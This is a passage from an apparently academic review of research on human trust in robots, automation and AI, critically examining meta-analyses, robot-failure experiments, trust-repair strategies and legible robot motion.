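Separate analyses found no significant effect of a robot's human-likeness on children's competence trust (0.17) or social trust (0.18). When both kinds of trust were in one model, the effect on competence trust became −0.26 (interval −0.45 to −0.07), while the effect on social trust stayed at 0.18 and was still not significant. In the combined model, then, children thought less of the competence of more human-like robots but were no less willing to confide in them.

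The competence effect changed sign between two models of the same data, which is worrying. A likely reason is that the two models weighted the studies differently. The estimate of real variation between studies was much higher in the separate model (a variance of 0.21) than in the combined one (0.04), and a higher estimate makes the weights of small and large studies more equal. Stower and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

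Stranger still, in Stower and colleagues' model for competence trust alone, children put far more trust in robots that made errors than in robots that did not (1.80, with an interval from 0.40 to 3.20). In the combined model the effect was 0.20 and not significant. The 1.80 figure comes from three effect sizes in two studies. According to Stower and colleagues' summary, one of those studies found that a robot lost credibility when its hint in a game proved wrong, but the outcome they used from that study was the robot's helpfulness. These numbers are not good evidence that children react to mistakes differently from adults, though they may well do so.

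Most of the studies were also too small to detect effects of this size. Those that compared separate groups on competence trust had 40 children on average. If the true effect is about 0.16, a study of that size has an 11 per cent chance of finding it. An 80 per cent chance would require 558 children in each group.

### Automation and AI

Researchers have studied trust in automation for longer than trust in robots, so there are more studies to pool. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, used 30 studies that compared conditions or groups and 16 that reported correlations. The machine's properties had an average effect of *g* = 0.53 and a correlation with trust of 0.41. The figures for the person's characteristics were 0.49 and 0.16. The correlations match the 2011 pattern for robots, in which the machine matters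 more than the person, but in the comparisons the two had almost equal effects. The team had too few effects to estimate the environment's effect. The 0.53 is an average across all the machine's properties, so it is not an estimate for reliability.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 65 articles and found that reliability and anthropomorphism (seeming human) were both significant predictors of trust in AI. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the factors they identified have no bearing on how well the AI performs. Their abstract does not give the sizes of these effects, but Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, does. Yu combined 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. The search for studies ended in April 2023, before much research on systems such as ChatGPT had accumulated.

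In Yu's analysis, the AI's performance had a correlation of 0.24 with trust. Several other properties of the AI had higher average correlations, including the quality of the information it gave (0.37), how human it seemed (0.32) and how transparent it was (0.26). The intervals around these figures overlap, so they do not establish a ranking, but they also do not support the idea that performance has the strongest correlation with trust.

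"Performance" here includes accuracy, ease of use, how much people expect the AI to help them, and reliability. Yu defines reliability as consistent behaviour over time, which is closer to predictability than to a success rate.

The thesis is most useful for showing how much the correlation for performance depends on the way researchers did their studies.

| Studies of AI performance and trust | Correlation (95% interval) |
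|---|---|
| All | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |
| Correlational | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47) |
| Experimental | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.20) |
| Trust measured as an attitude | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.38) |
| Trust measured as an intention | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41) |
| Trust measured as behaviour | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) |

When people rate both a system and their trust in it, someone who likes the system tends to rate both highly. Experiments avoid this by varying the system's performance directly, and in Yu's data their average effect is less than half as large as in the rating studies. For two equal groups, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.30, well below the 0.71 that the 2011 analysis gave for robot performance. Some of that gap may come from experimenters creating smaller differences in performance.

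The lower figure for behaviour suggests that a system's performance changes what people say about it more than what they do with it, although the difference between the measures was not statistically significant. Yu also found a correlation of only 0.26 between trust as an attitude and trust as behaviour in studies that measured both, which agrees with Patton and Wickens's result for automation.

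Trust was negatively correlated with success (−0.38) in the few studies, from two articles, that measured how well people did at a task with an AI's help. In one article, people designed meals, and those who trusted the AI more relied more on its wrong predictions. This is overtrust, but there is too little data to show how common it is.

These analyses still give no separate figure for predictability. The closest factor is explainability, which is how far a system lets people understand why it produced a result. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. An explanation may help someone predict what a system will do next, but it often comes only after the system has acted. People can also predict a robot's behaviour without an explanation, as when a porter learns that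 a robot always jams at a certain door without knowing why.

### Repeated participants and missing studies

Meta-analysts tend to treat effect sizes as independent, but one experiment often supplies several. One study in McKenna and colleagues' list had 73 participants and compared three versions of a robot's dialogue. It contributed three effects, one for each pair of versions. Each is listed with a sample of 49, so the 73 people are counted as 147. A model that doesn't account for this overlap gives the study too much weight and makes the final interval too narrow.

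Meta-analyses can handle dependence between effects from the same study in several ways, but each has drawbacks. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust between people, averaged repeated effects for the same pair of variables so that each sample counted once, which loses detail. Stower and colleagues built the dependence into their models, but most of the studies they included did not report the correlations this requires, so they had to assume values. McKenna and colleagues compared a three-level model, designed for effects nested within studies, with a simpler two-level model and reported the simpler one.

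Unpublished studies are harder to correct for. Journals may prefer striking results, and the usual check is a funnel plot, which sets each effect against its precision. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one side of the plot's wide end will be empty. Stower and colleagues found a lopsided plot for competence trust in children, and they got no unpublished data when they wrote to researchers in the field. Yu found no such asymmetry across all the AI studies together, and calculated that more than 1.3 million unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to cancel the overall result. But that result averages everything from the user's age to the AI's transparency, so the figure does not show that the effect of any single factor is robust, though Yu also checked each relationship separately.

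Incomplete reporting may remove even more evidence than publication bias does. Yu included 104 articles and had to exclude 67 others because they lacked a sample size or a usable effect size. McKenna and colleagues lost three-quarters of their final 85 articles for much the same reason. Nobody knows whether the missing studies would have agreed with the rest.

Some of the disagreement between the remaining studies may come from their questionnaires. In the review by de Souza and colleagues, seven articles used a validated trust scale and nine used questions written for the particular study.

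### Carrying results from one kind of system to another

The analyses of robots, automation and AI show that a machine's own properties affect how much people trust it, but the results are less consistent on which properties matter and by how much. The clearest example is human-likeness, which was associated with more trust in Yu's AI studies but with less competence trust in the combined model for children. A designer who relied on Yu's result to make a classroom robot more human-like might lead children to doubt the robot's ability.

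The strongest predictors of trust also vary with who or what is being trusted. In the 2023 analysis of trust between people, the strongest predictors in experiments were the other person's reputation and how close the two people were. The analysis included only 60 experimental effects, compared with 2,125 correlations, and experimenters rarely vary a colleague's failure rate as they would a machine's. The difference between people and machines may therefore partly reflect what researchers chose to test.

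The analyses are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Overlapping teams produced the analyses of trust in robots, automation, AI and people. Schaefer and colleagues describe their automation analysis as an expansion of the earlier robot one, so some studies may appear in both. The 2011 robot analysis already included an air-defence program and cockpit equipment. In an Army report with nearly the same title, Schaefer, Billings and colleagues reason that automation is a key dimension of a robot, so findings about trust in one should inform the other. That may be right, but they started from this assumption and did not use their averages to test it.

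A better approach is to compare kinds of system within a single analysis. Kaplan and colleagues examined whether results differed between chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Yu compared robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and AI embedded in other software without a visible identity. The correlation between a person's attitude towards AI and their trust was 0.77 for robots, 0.28 for virtual agents and 0.12 for embedded AI. The interval for robots extends to 1.23, which is impossible for a correlation and reflects the small number of studies. Experience with AI was more strongly associated with trust in virtual agents than with trust in embedded AI. Older people trusted virtual agents slightly more than younger people did, but embedded AI slightly less.

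For performance, Yu reports no difference between the three. This comparison matters most for applying results on failure from one to another. A 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley, which Yu cites, gave reason to expect a difference, with low reliability harming trust more in embedded AI than in robots. But Yu's result does not show that people respond to failure in the same way across all three. Studies of robots also differ from studies of software in their tasks, participants and measures, and any of these could hide a real difference or create a false one.

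An experiment could settle whether findings about failure transfer between robots and on-screen programs by giving people one or the other and making it fail either rarely or often. If frequent failure lowered trust by the same amount in both, researchers could apply findings about failure in one to the other with some confidence. One of McKenna and colleagues' studies compared a robot with a tablet, but that comparison shows only which of the two people trust more when both work. Ross's experiment came closer, but it used photographs of robots instead of physical ones.

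The pooled evidence is even thinner for systems that keep learning while in use. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish four types of AI and Yu distinguishes three, but neither classification separates systems that keep learning from those that do not. McKenna and colleagues discarded their only comparison between an algorithm that learned and one that did not.

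## Experiments on robot failures

The meta-analyses pooled few experiments in which a robot failed. Researchers who make a robot fail on purpose can choose when and how it fails and what it does next, so their experiments measure the effect of failure on trust more directly.

### When the robot fails

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, varied the timing of failures. Their 24 participants drove a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task that kept them too busy to finish in time without the robot's autonomous mode. They could switch to a shared mode, in which they did more of the driving. In some runs the autonomous mode became unreliable for a stretch near the start, in the middle or towards the end. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them.

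The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. However, a regression analysis showed that people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data. People switched modes 125 times in runs where reliability dropped early, 181 times where it dropped in the middle and 94 times where it dropped late. Only 39 of these 400 switches came in response to the system's warning of an error.

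Among the people who switched after a warning, those who let more warnings pass first trusted the robot less (*r* = −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (*r* = 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures cannot tell the robot's errors from their own, and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler possibility is that people who stayed in autonomous mode longer heard more warnings, whatever they thought of the robot, because that mode was the unreliable one.

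In a 2013 follow-up, the same team had people report changes in their trust during the run. Trust fell after an early drop in reliability, but the questionnaire at the end of the run did not show this loss, which made early failures look harmless. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. Giving operators feedback changed how they divided control with the robot, independently of how much they trusted it. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, feedback about the robot's status can improve trust.

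In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about early failures. They took 154 people through an interactive story about a virtual robot, and had another six meet a physical robot, a Care-O-bot 4, repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they came at the start of the interaction and when their consequences were severe. Six people are too few to show much about timing, so that finding depends mainly on the interactive story.

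The two results are compatible. An early failure may reduce trust more than a late one and still have less effect on the final rating, because more successes follow it and trust has more time to recover. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would have to measure trust the same number of trials after each failure, as well as at the end.

### What kind of failure it is

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a robot reaches for a bottle and knocks it away. In a *lapse*, the agent starts with the right plan but loses track of it, as when a robot freezes halfway through a task. In a *mistake*, the plan itself is wrong, as when a robot smoothly picks up the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.

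Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They recruited 326 people online and showed each one of 11 videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Five videos showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed a success alone. Everyone then watched two more successes.

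Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues counted the rating as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so scores run from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). They call this score *perceived reliability* and do not treat it as a measure of trust. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

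| What the robot did | Failure only (standard error) | Failure, then success (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 (0.84) | +0.23 (0.69) |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 (0.87) | +1.60 (0.70) |
| Mistake: put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 (0.82) | +1.13 (0.69) |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 (0.84) | +0.61 (0.69) |
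| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 (0.90) | +1.93 (0.71) |

The video with no failure raised the score by 1.31.

Violette and colleagues conclude that mistakes do less damage than slips or lapses. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the five failures was significant before they corrected for running three tests (*p* = 0.034) but not afterwards (*p* = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05). The result for the thermos is also hard to use, because 42 per cent of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded. Hardly anyone thought so for the other failures. The marker lowered the score by 1.72 less than the slip did, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is √(0.84² + 0.82²), or about 1.17.

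If mistakes really do reduce trust less than other failures, the reason may be that participants were betting on whether the robot would get the bottle into the bin. A robot that puts a stapler in the bin has shown that it can grip an object and drop it in the right place, while one that pushes the bottle across the table has not. One participant wrote of the robot with the stapler, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." Some participants who saw the marker video thought the robot had disobeyed, which is a doubt about its motives more than its skill.

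The ranking might well be reversed in someone's home. After the slip, the bottle is still on the table and the owner has lost a few seconds, but after the mistake she has to retrieve her thermos from the rubbish. A bet on the robot's next attempt does not measure how serious a failure would be, although Rossi and colleagues found that errors with severe consequences were more damaging. Trust in Lee and See's sense should reflect that severity, because it concerns whether the robot will help people achieve their goals, which usually include keeping their belongings.

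*On the impact of different types of errors on trust in human-robot interaction* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) reports two laboratory studies, with 160 participants in total, that measured trust by questionnaire and by behaviour. Errors in general had a weak effect on both measures, and no type of error differed significantly from another. According to Violette and colleagues' summary of one task, in which a robot approached people socially, slips and mistakes had the same effect on trust. Together, the two papers show that failure lowers people's opinion of a robot, but neither establishes a reliable ranking of failures.

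### What people report and what they do

Most of these results concern what people say or predict rather than how they treat the robot. Several experiments suggest that people often treat a robot the same way after it fails.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had 40 people spend time with a home companion robot that either worked properly or visibly malfunctioned. The robot then asked them to do some odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. People who had seen it malfunction rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but the malfunctions had no substantial effect on whether they did as it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, particularly on whether its effects could be undone.

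*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a more alarming case. A robot first guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 followed it. In a small additional study, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

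This was a surprise partly because the team's own earlier study, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), had found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a similar guidance task. In other experiments, the team used computer simulations and recorded whether people chose to use the robot again. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) review the series in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* and acknowledge that some results support their theory of trust and others conflict with it.

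An obvious objection to the evacuation result is that participants may have followed the robot because they were in an experiment. People who sign up for a study usually want to be helpful, and they assume that a university will keep them safe. Researchers call such pressures *demand effects*. If they explain the result, following the robot shows trust in the experimenters and is only weak evidence of trust in the robot. The same objection applies to the orange juice, since someone may pour it on a stranger's plant because she assumes that the stranger planned for it.

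Some evidence counts against demand effects as an explanation. The participants in the evacuation did not know that an emergency was coming, and had only moments to work out what the smoke meant. Simple obedience also does not explain why Salem and colleagues' participants complied more readily with some requests than with others. People in the simulations also knew that they were in a study, yet they stopped trusting a robot that had failed them, so demand effects would have to operate in a real corridor but not in a virtual one. They might, because ignoring an instruction is less awkward when nobody else is in the room, but that needs separate evidence.

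I think a more important problem is that the robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A person could reasonably think it was bad at finding meeting rooms but designed for evacuations. That would be trust with high specificity, to use Lee and See's term, even if it was misplaced. Following the robot would then be a poor test of whether trust had survived the earlier failure, because that failure was at a different job.

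The finding that all 26 people followed the robot is also less precise than it sounds, because only 13 of them had seen it perform badly. All 13 followed it, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 75 to 100 per cent for the true share. The earlier failure could therefore have put off up to a quarter of people, and the experiment might still have missed it. Everyone in the comparison group followed the robot too, so the results cannot show that the failures made a difference.

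Demand effects can distort questionnaires too, perhaps more easily. A participant who is asked how much she trusts a robot just after watching it crash can guess what answer the researcher expects. The betting study reduces this problem because participants could lose money by betting the way they thought the researcher wanted. Their bets still fell after slips and lapses, which suggests that failures change what people expect and not only what they report.

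Failures do change some behaviour. In *Failure Is an Option*, a master's thesis on the severity of robot errors, Morales Garza (2018) found that most people helped a robot when it failed, but were more likely to help if they had not seen it fail before. In the slalom experiment, drops in reliability changed how often people switched modes. The evidence that failures do not affect reliance comes mostly from situations in which a robot asks for something unusual or urgent and people know little about what would happen if they refused.

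### What restores trust

The simplest way to restore trust after a robot fails is for it to succeed. In the betting study, when a video showed a successful attempt as well as a failure, scores did not differ significantly from those after a success alone. Among people who had seen only a failure, scores recovered over the next two videos, which both showed successes, and ended above their starting point. By then, 95 per cent of all participants were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

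Violette and colleagues take this as a sign that people are forgiving, but their data also show a lasting effect. After the first video, people who had seen only a failure were 2.76 points behind the rest. After two successes, the gap was still 0.70 points, with averages of 3.88 and 4.58. This gap is about 0.6 standard deviations because most people's ratings were similar by then, though it looks small on an 11-point range. Part of it may reflect the extra success that the other group had usually seen.

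A robot can also speak after a failure, and the best-known strategies are to apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology in the study mentioned earlier, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two building-site tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

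| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The students' average trust was 65.3 before they met the robot. The apology recovered 44 per cent of the lost trust in the first task [(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 0.44] and 38 per cent in the second. Ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot seemed recovered more than ratings of its competence. This makes sense, because an apology is evidence of the robot's manners but provides little evidence of whether it can count.

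Every participant received the apology, so Naderi and colleagues cannot say how much trust would have returned without it. People may calm down after a failure, or feel that a second questionnaire calls for a different answer. A comparison group with a silent robot would have separated these effects from that of the apology. The five participants who began with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot less after the first apology, and several of them said that on a noisy site where time is short, an apology is worth less than immediate action.

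The reason a robot gives for a failure also affects trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military patrols behind a virtual partner that was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. On each patrol, a bomb exploded harmlessly a few metres ahead. On one patrol, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, the partner admitted that it had exposed the participant to danger.

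The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
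| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the explosion but before any explanation, the students gave almost identical ratings on the two patrols. The later differences therefore come from the explanations. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how trust would have changed without one. An error did no lasting damage to the partner's benevolence score, but a deliberate risk made it fall further. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a human, but both were characters on a screen and each group had only 22 people.

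Ratings of the partner's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after it admitted that its sensor was weak, although Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to hold them back. They suggest that the words "I failed to advise you correctly" worked as an apology, and that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. The result is worrying for trust calibration because students thought better of the partner's ability after learning that its equipment could not reliably find explosives, which is a reason to expect another explosion. Whether they would also have relied on it more is unclear, since the explanation had no significant effect on whether they wanted the same partner again.

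The explanation about choosing the faster route may have been the more useful one, because students could learn from it what the partner would prioritise next time. A student who valued safety over speed had good reason to trust the partner less, and a repair strategy that restored her trust at that point would have misled her.

Other work on trust repair gives mixed results. Kox and colleagues note that some researchers have found that denials work better after breaches of integrity and apologies after failures of ability, while others have found the reverse. Esterwood and Robert studied repeated failures. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), they had 400 people work online with a robot that picked boxes in a warehouse. It made three mistakes in ten boxes, and after each one it apologised, made a promise or denied responsibility. How well apologies and promises worked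 depended on how much of a mind people saw in the robot. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), they compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and found that none of them fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after repeated failures, with denials doing worst.

The timing of an attempt to repair trust may also matter. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, found that a delayed attempt worked better than an early one, which agrees with previous results. If that holds up, experiments that measure trust right after an immediate apology may underestimate how effective apologies can be. A robot that delays its apology until it next needs someone's cooperation might be more persuasive without being more reliable.

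### From one failure to a failure rate

These experiments mostly compare a robot that fails once with a robot that does not fail. A failure rate, by contrast, describes a long series of attempts, so a short session gives people little information about it. A robot that fails on 5 per cent of jobs has a 19 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first four jobs, while one that fails on 20 per cent has a 41 per cent chance of completing all four. Someone who judged the two robots on those jobs could prefer the one that fails more often.

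A sharp fall in trust after a single failure can be reasonable when people have seen little of the robot's work. Participants in Naderi and colleagues' study had seen the robot do two jobs and get one wrong. Their ratings of how well it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 out of 100, close to its 50% success rate. A porter who has watched a robot make 500 deliveries should lose much less trust after the next failure, but none of the laboratory sessions gave people that much experience.

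The same study shows why the failure rate alone may not predict what people do. After the first task, 90 per cent of participants were willing to give the robot another chance, but after the second only 63 per cent were. The robot had failed half of its attempts both times, first one of two and then two of four. Some people may have been counting failures, and those who gave up on the robot commonly complained of two errors in two simple tasks. Others may reasonably have concluded that the first failure was no accident. Average trust fell only slightly, from 65.2 after the first task to 61.0 after the second, so the change would have been hard to foresee from a questionnaire alone.

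Schaefer varied a robot's failure rate while developing the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. In an experiment published in 2016, 81 students watched two videos of a simulated military robot that kept watch behind a building and announced any people it saw. Each video contained eight targets. The robot reported all eight in the first video and two in the second. Trust rose above its starting level after the first video and fell below it after the second, and these changes were very large compared with the variation between individuals' responses.

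Unsurprisingly, the experiment shows that people notice the difference between a perfect robot and one that misses three-quarters of its targets, but it shows less about smaller differences. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so people may have rated the second robot lower because they had already seen the first. They may also have answered the scale's percentage items by reporting what they had just seen. Schaefer also used the experiment to refine the scale, removing two of the 42 items because their scores did not change.

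Ross's experiments with on-screen aids are still better evidence on failure rate because they compared several levels of reliability. They suggest that people may be fairly insensitive to differences in the middle of that range, though a physical robot's failures are often more visible than an aid's and sometimes more expensive.

People can also trust two robots differently when both fail at the same rate. In the slalom experiment, moving the unreliable stretch changed how often people switched modes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) examines how the type and sequence of repeated failures, and the robot's awareness of them, affect people's perceptions. Consistency could matter a great deal in practice, as it does for the porter with the two linen robots.

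A hospital choosing between those two robots would want to know whether its staff could tell a 5 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one, and whether they would supervise the robots accordingly. People would need dozens of attempts with each robot to learn the difference. Participants in the experiments with physical robots had far fewer, so the results show that people respond to failure, but not how closely their trust follows the failure rate.

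## Experiments on robot behaviour and predictability

Researchers have shown that a robot's movement, attentiveness and failures can affect how much people say they trust it. They have rarely tested whether predictability also affects reported trust when the failure rate stays constant.

### How a robot moves

In *Considering the bystander's perspective for indirect human-robot interaction*, Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010) asked people how much they trusted robots that behaved in different ways. People generally trusted slower behaviour more, but the six effects ranged from −0.26 to 1.54, so speed seems to have mattered a great deal in some comparisons and hardly at all in others.

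Hancock and colleagues list the six effects without saying which behaviours each one compares. Three are small (−0.26, 0.19 and 0.23) and three are very large (1.30, 1.41 and 1.54). People may have trusted three of the four behaviours about equally and the fourth much less. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include the fourth behaviour would then give large effects, and the other three would give small ones.

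Tsui and colleagues' six effects for robot type have a similar pattern, with three between −0.94 and −0.72 and three between 0.10 and 0.42. The type that differs from the others may be a machine with a human operator, because Hancock and colleagues note that people trusted a human operator more than a robot with no apparent operator. This explanation is a guess, and the small effects for speed do not add up quite as differences between three averages should. If it is right, people distrusted one behaviour, probably the fastest, rather than trusting the robot a little more each time it slowed down. In that case, the average effect of 0.74 does not describe any of the comparisons.

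Research on comfort also suggests that speed may matter only above some threshold. Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Delivery Robot Speed on Passersby's Perceived Comfort and Safety*, point out that earlier researchers limited their robot to 3.6 km/h, while people normally walk at about 5.1 km/h. A robot that slow may not bother anyone, in which case changing its speed would make no visible difference.

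A robot's distance from people may affect their trust more than its speed does. *Human-Robot Interaction: Proximity And Speed* describes an experiment that combined two speeds of approach with two distances and measured trust with two questionnaires. Distance had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01) and accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in trust. Speed accounted for about 4 per cent. The paper calls this effect significant too, but its *p* value of 0.059 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

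*But Where Are You Going?*, a paper on mobile robots that share spaces with people, reviews evidence that faster robot movement raises people's ratings of workload and anxiety, especially at close range. This makes the trust ratings harder to interpret, because someone who feels nervous next to a fast robot may give it a low score even if she expects it to do its job.

How smoothly a robot moves may also affect trust. The master's thesis *A Shaky Foundation for Trust* (van den Brule, 2010) treated a robot's movement style and its task performance as separate influences on trust. Van den Brule and colleagues later compared smooth movements with trembling ones. According to a later thesis, *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), the difference affected how trustworthy the robot seemed when people watched it on film, but not when they met it in immersive virtual reality. The 2013 thesis examines whether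 task length could explain this. It might, because people who have not yet seen a robot work can judge it by little besides its appearance and movements. If they take steady movement as a sign of competence, its influence should fade as they watch the robot succeed or fail.

### Predictable and legible motion

People can also infer what a robot is about to do from its path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, developed a way to plan movements that reveal a robot's goal early. They call such motion *legible* and distinguish it from *predictable* motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. This meaning of "predictable" is narrower than the one used so far, because it concerns only the robot's path.

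A robot's most predictable movement may not be the one that reveals its goal soonest. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a red mug on a table that also holds a blue one. Both mugs are 40 cm in front of its hand, the red one 10 cm to the left and the blue one 10 cm to the right. If a woman watching knows the goal, she expects the hand to take the direct route, so that route is the predictable one. If she does not know, the direct route gives her little help at first in telling which mug the arm is reaching for, because it leads only slightly to the left. A path that swings well out to the left would rule out the blue mug sooner, but it would look odd to someone who already knew the goal.

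Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer as someone who assumes that the robot acts efficiently. She compares the path so far with the best route to each possible goal, and doubts any goal for which the robot would have gone out of its way. In a simplified version that counts only distance, the detour for a goal is

distance already moved + shortest distance left to the goal − direct distance from the start.

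The odds of red against blue are then exp[(detour for blue − detour for red) / *k*], where a smaller *k* means each extra centimetre changes the observer's judgement more. In this example, *k* is 4 cm and she thought the two mugs equally likely at the start.

On the direct route, the hand is 20 cm forward and 5 cm to the left at the halfway point. The detour is zero for the red mug and 4.4 cm for the blue one. The odds in favour of red are exp(4.4 / 4), or about 3 to 1, so the observer gives red a probability of 75 per cent. If the hand has instead moved in a straight line to a point 20 cm forward and 15 cm to the left, the detours are 4.4 cm and 15.8 cm. The odds are then about 17 to 1, and the probability of red is about 95 per cent. This route makes the target clearer, but the whole path is 11 per cent longer.

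Dragan and Srinivasa studied legible motion, in which a robot departs from the expected path to make its goal clearer. They limited how far the path could depart and tested the results on people with no experience of the method. Legible motion made the robot's goal easier to recognise within the limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended. The limit is called a "trust region", a term from mathematical optimisation that is unrelated to trust in robots.

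These studies concerned what observers inferred from the movement and how sure they were, rather than whether they trusted the robot. Later writers have still sometimes cited research on predictable motion to support claims about trust. *Can I Just Pass by?*, a paper on industrial transport robots, cites Dragan and colleagues' 2013 work for the appropriately hedged statement that predictable motion "supposedly" helps people to trust and understand a robot.

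In a later experiment more relevant to trust, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people carry out a physical task with a robot that used one of three kinds of motion. Legible motion was planned to show the robot's intent, and predictable motion to match what the person expected. Functional motion was planned only to reach the goal without hitting anything. People worked with the robot more fluently when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. Functional motion could disrupt coordination, which made the task less efficient and gave people a worse impression of the collaboration.

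*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a thesis that includes this line of work, concludes that predictable and legible motion improved subjective ratings "such as trust or comfort". This is the most direct experimental support so far for the idea that people trust a robot more when they can foresee what it will do. It is also evidence for *transparency*, which here means designing a robot to show what it is doing and what it will do next. Robots often provide this information through a screen or a spoken explanation, but in this experiment they conveyed it through movement.

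An important strength of the design is that all three kinds of motion were meant to get the robot to its goal, so the experimenters changed how easily people could read the robot without making it fail more often. However, they did not keep the team's performance constant. A person who cannot tell where the arm is going has to wait and see, and may then rate the robot lower for being slow to work with. The lower ratings for functional motion could therefore come from poorer teamwork as well as from the robot being hard to predict. Trust also differs from comfort, since someone can be comfortable beside an arm without expecting it to do its job well.

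### Separating predictability from reliability

A robot can take an unexpected path and still succeed, so experiments on motion can separate predictability from reliability. This is harder when people are predicting whether the robot will succeed at all.

When a robot fails at random, like the hospital's Robot B, the best forecast is that every trip will succeed. That forecast is right 95 per cent of the time if the robot fails on 5 per cent of its trips, but only 75 per cent if it fails on 25 per cent. As long as the robot succeeds more often than it fails, the accuracy of the best forecast equals the robot's reliability. An experimenter who lowers one therefore lowers the other, and cannot tell which reduced people's trust. Ross's experiments with on-screen aids have this problem unless participants could learn which cases the aids got wrong.

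When a robot succeeds less than 50 per cent of the time, further failures make it more predictable. If it fails on 90 per cent of its trips, anyone who forecasts failure will be right nine times in ten. People are unlikely to trust such a robot more than one that succeeds half the time, so predictability alone can hardly be enough for trust. It could still matter among robots that work reasonably well, which are the ones people consider using.

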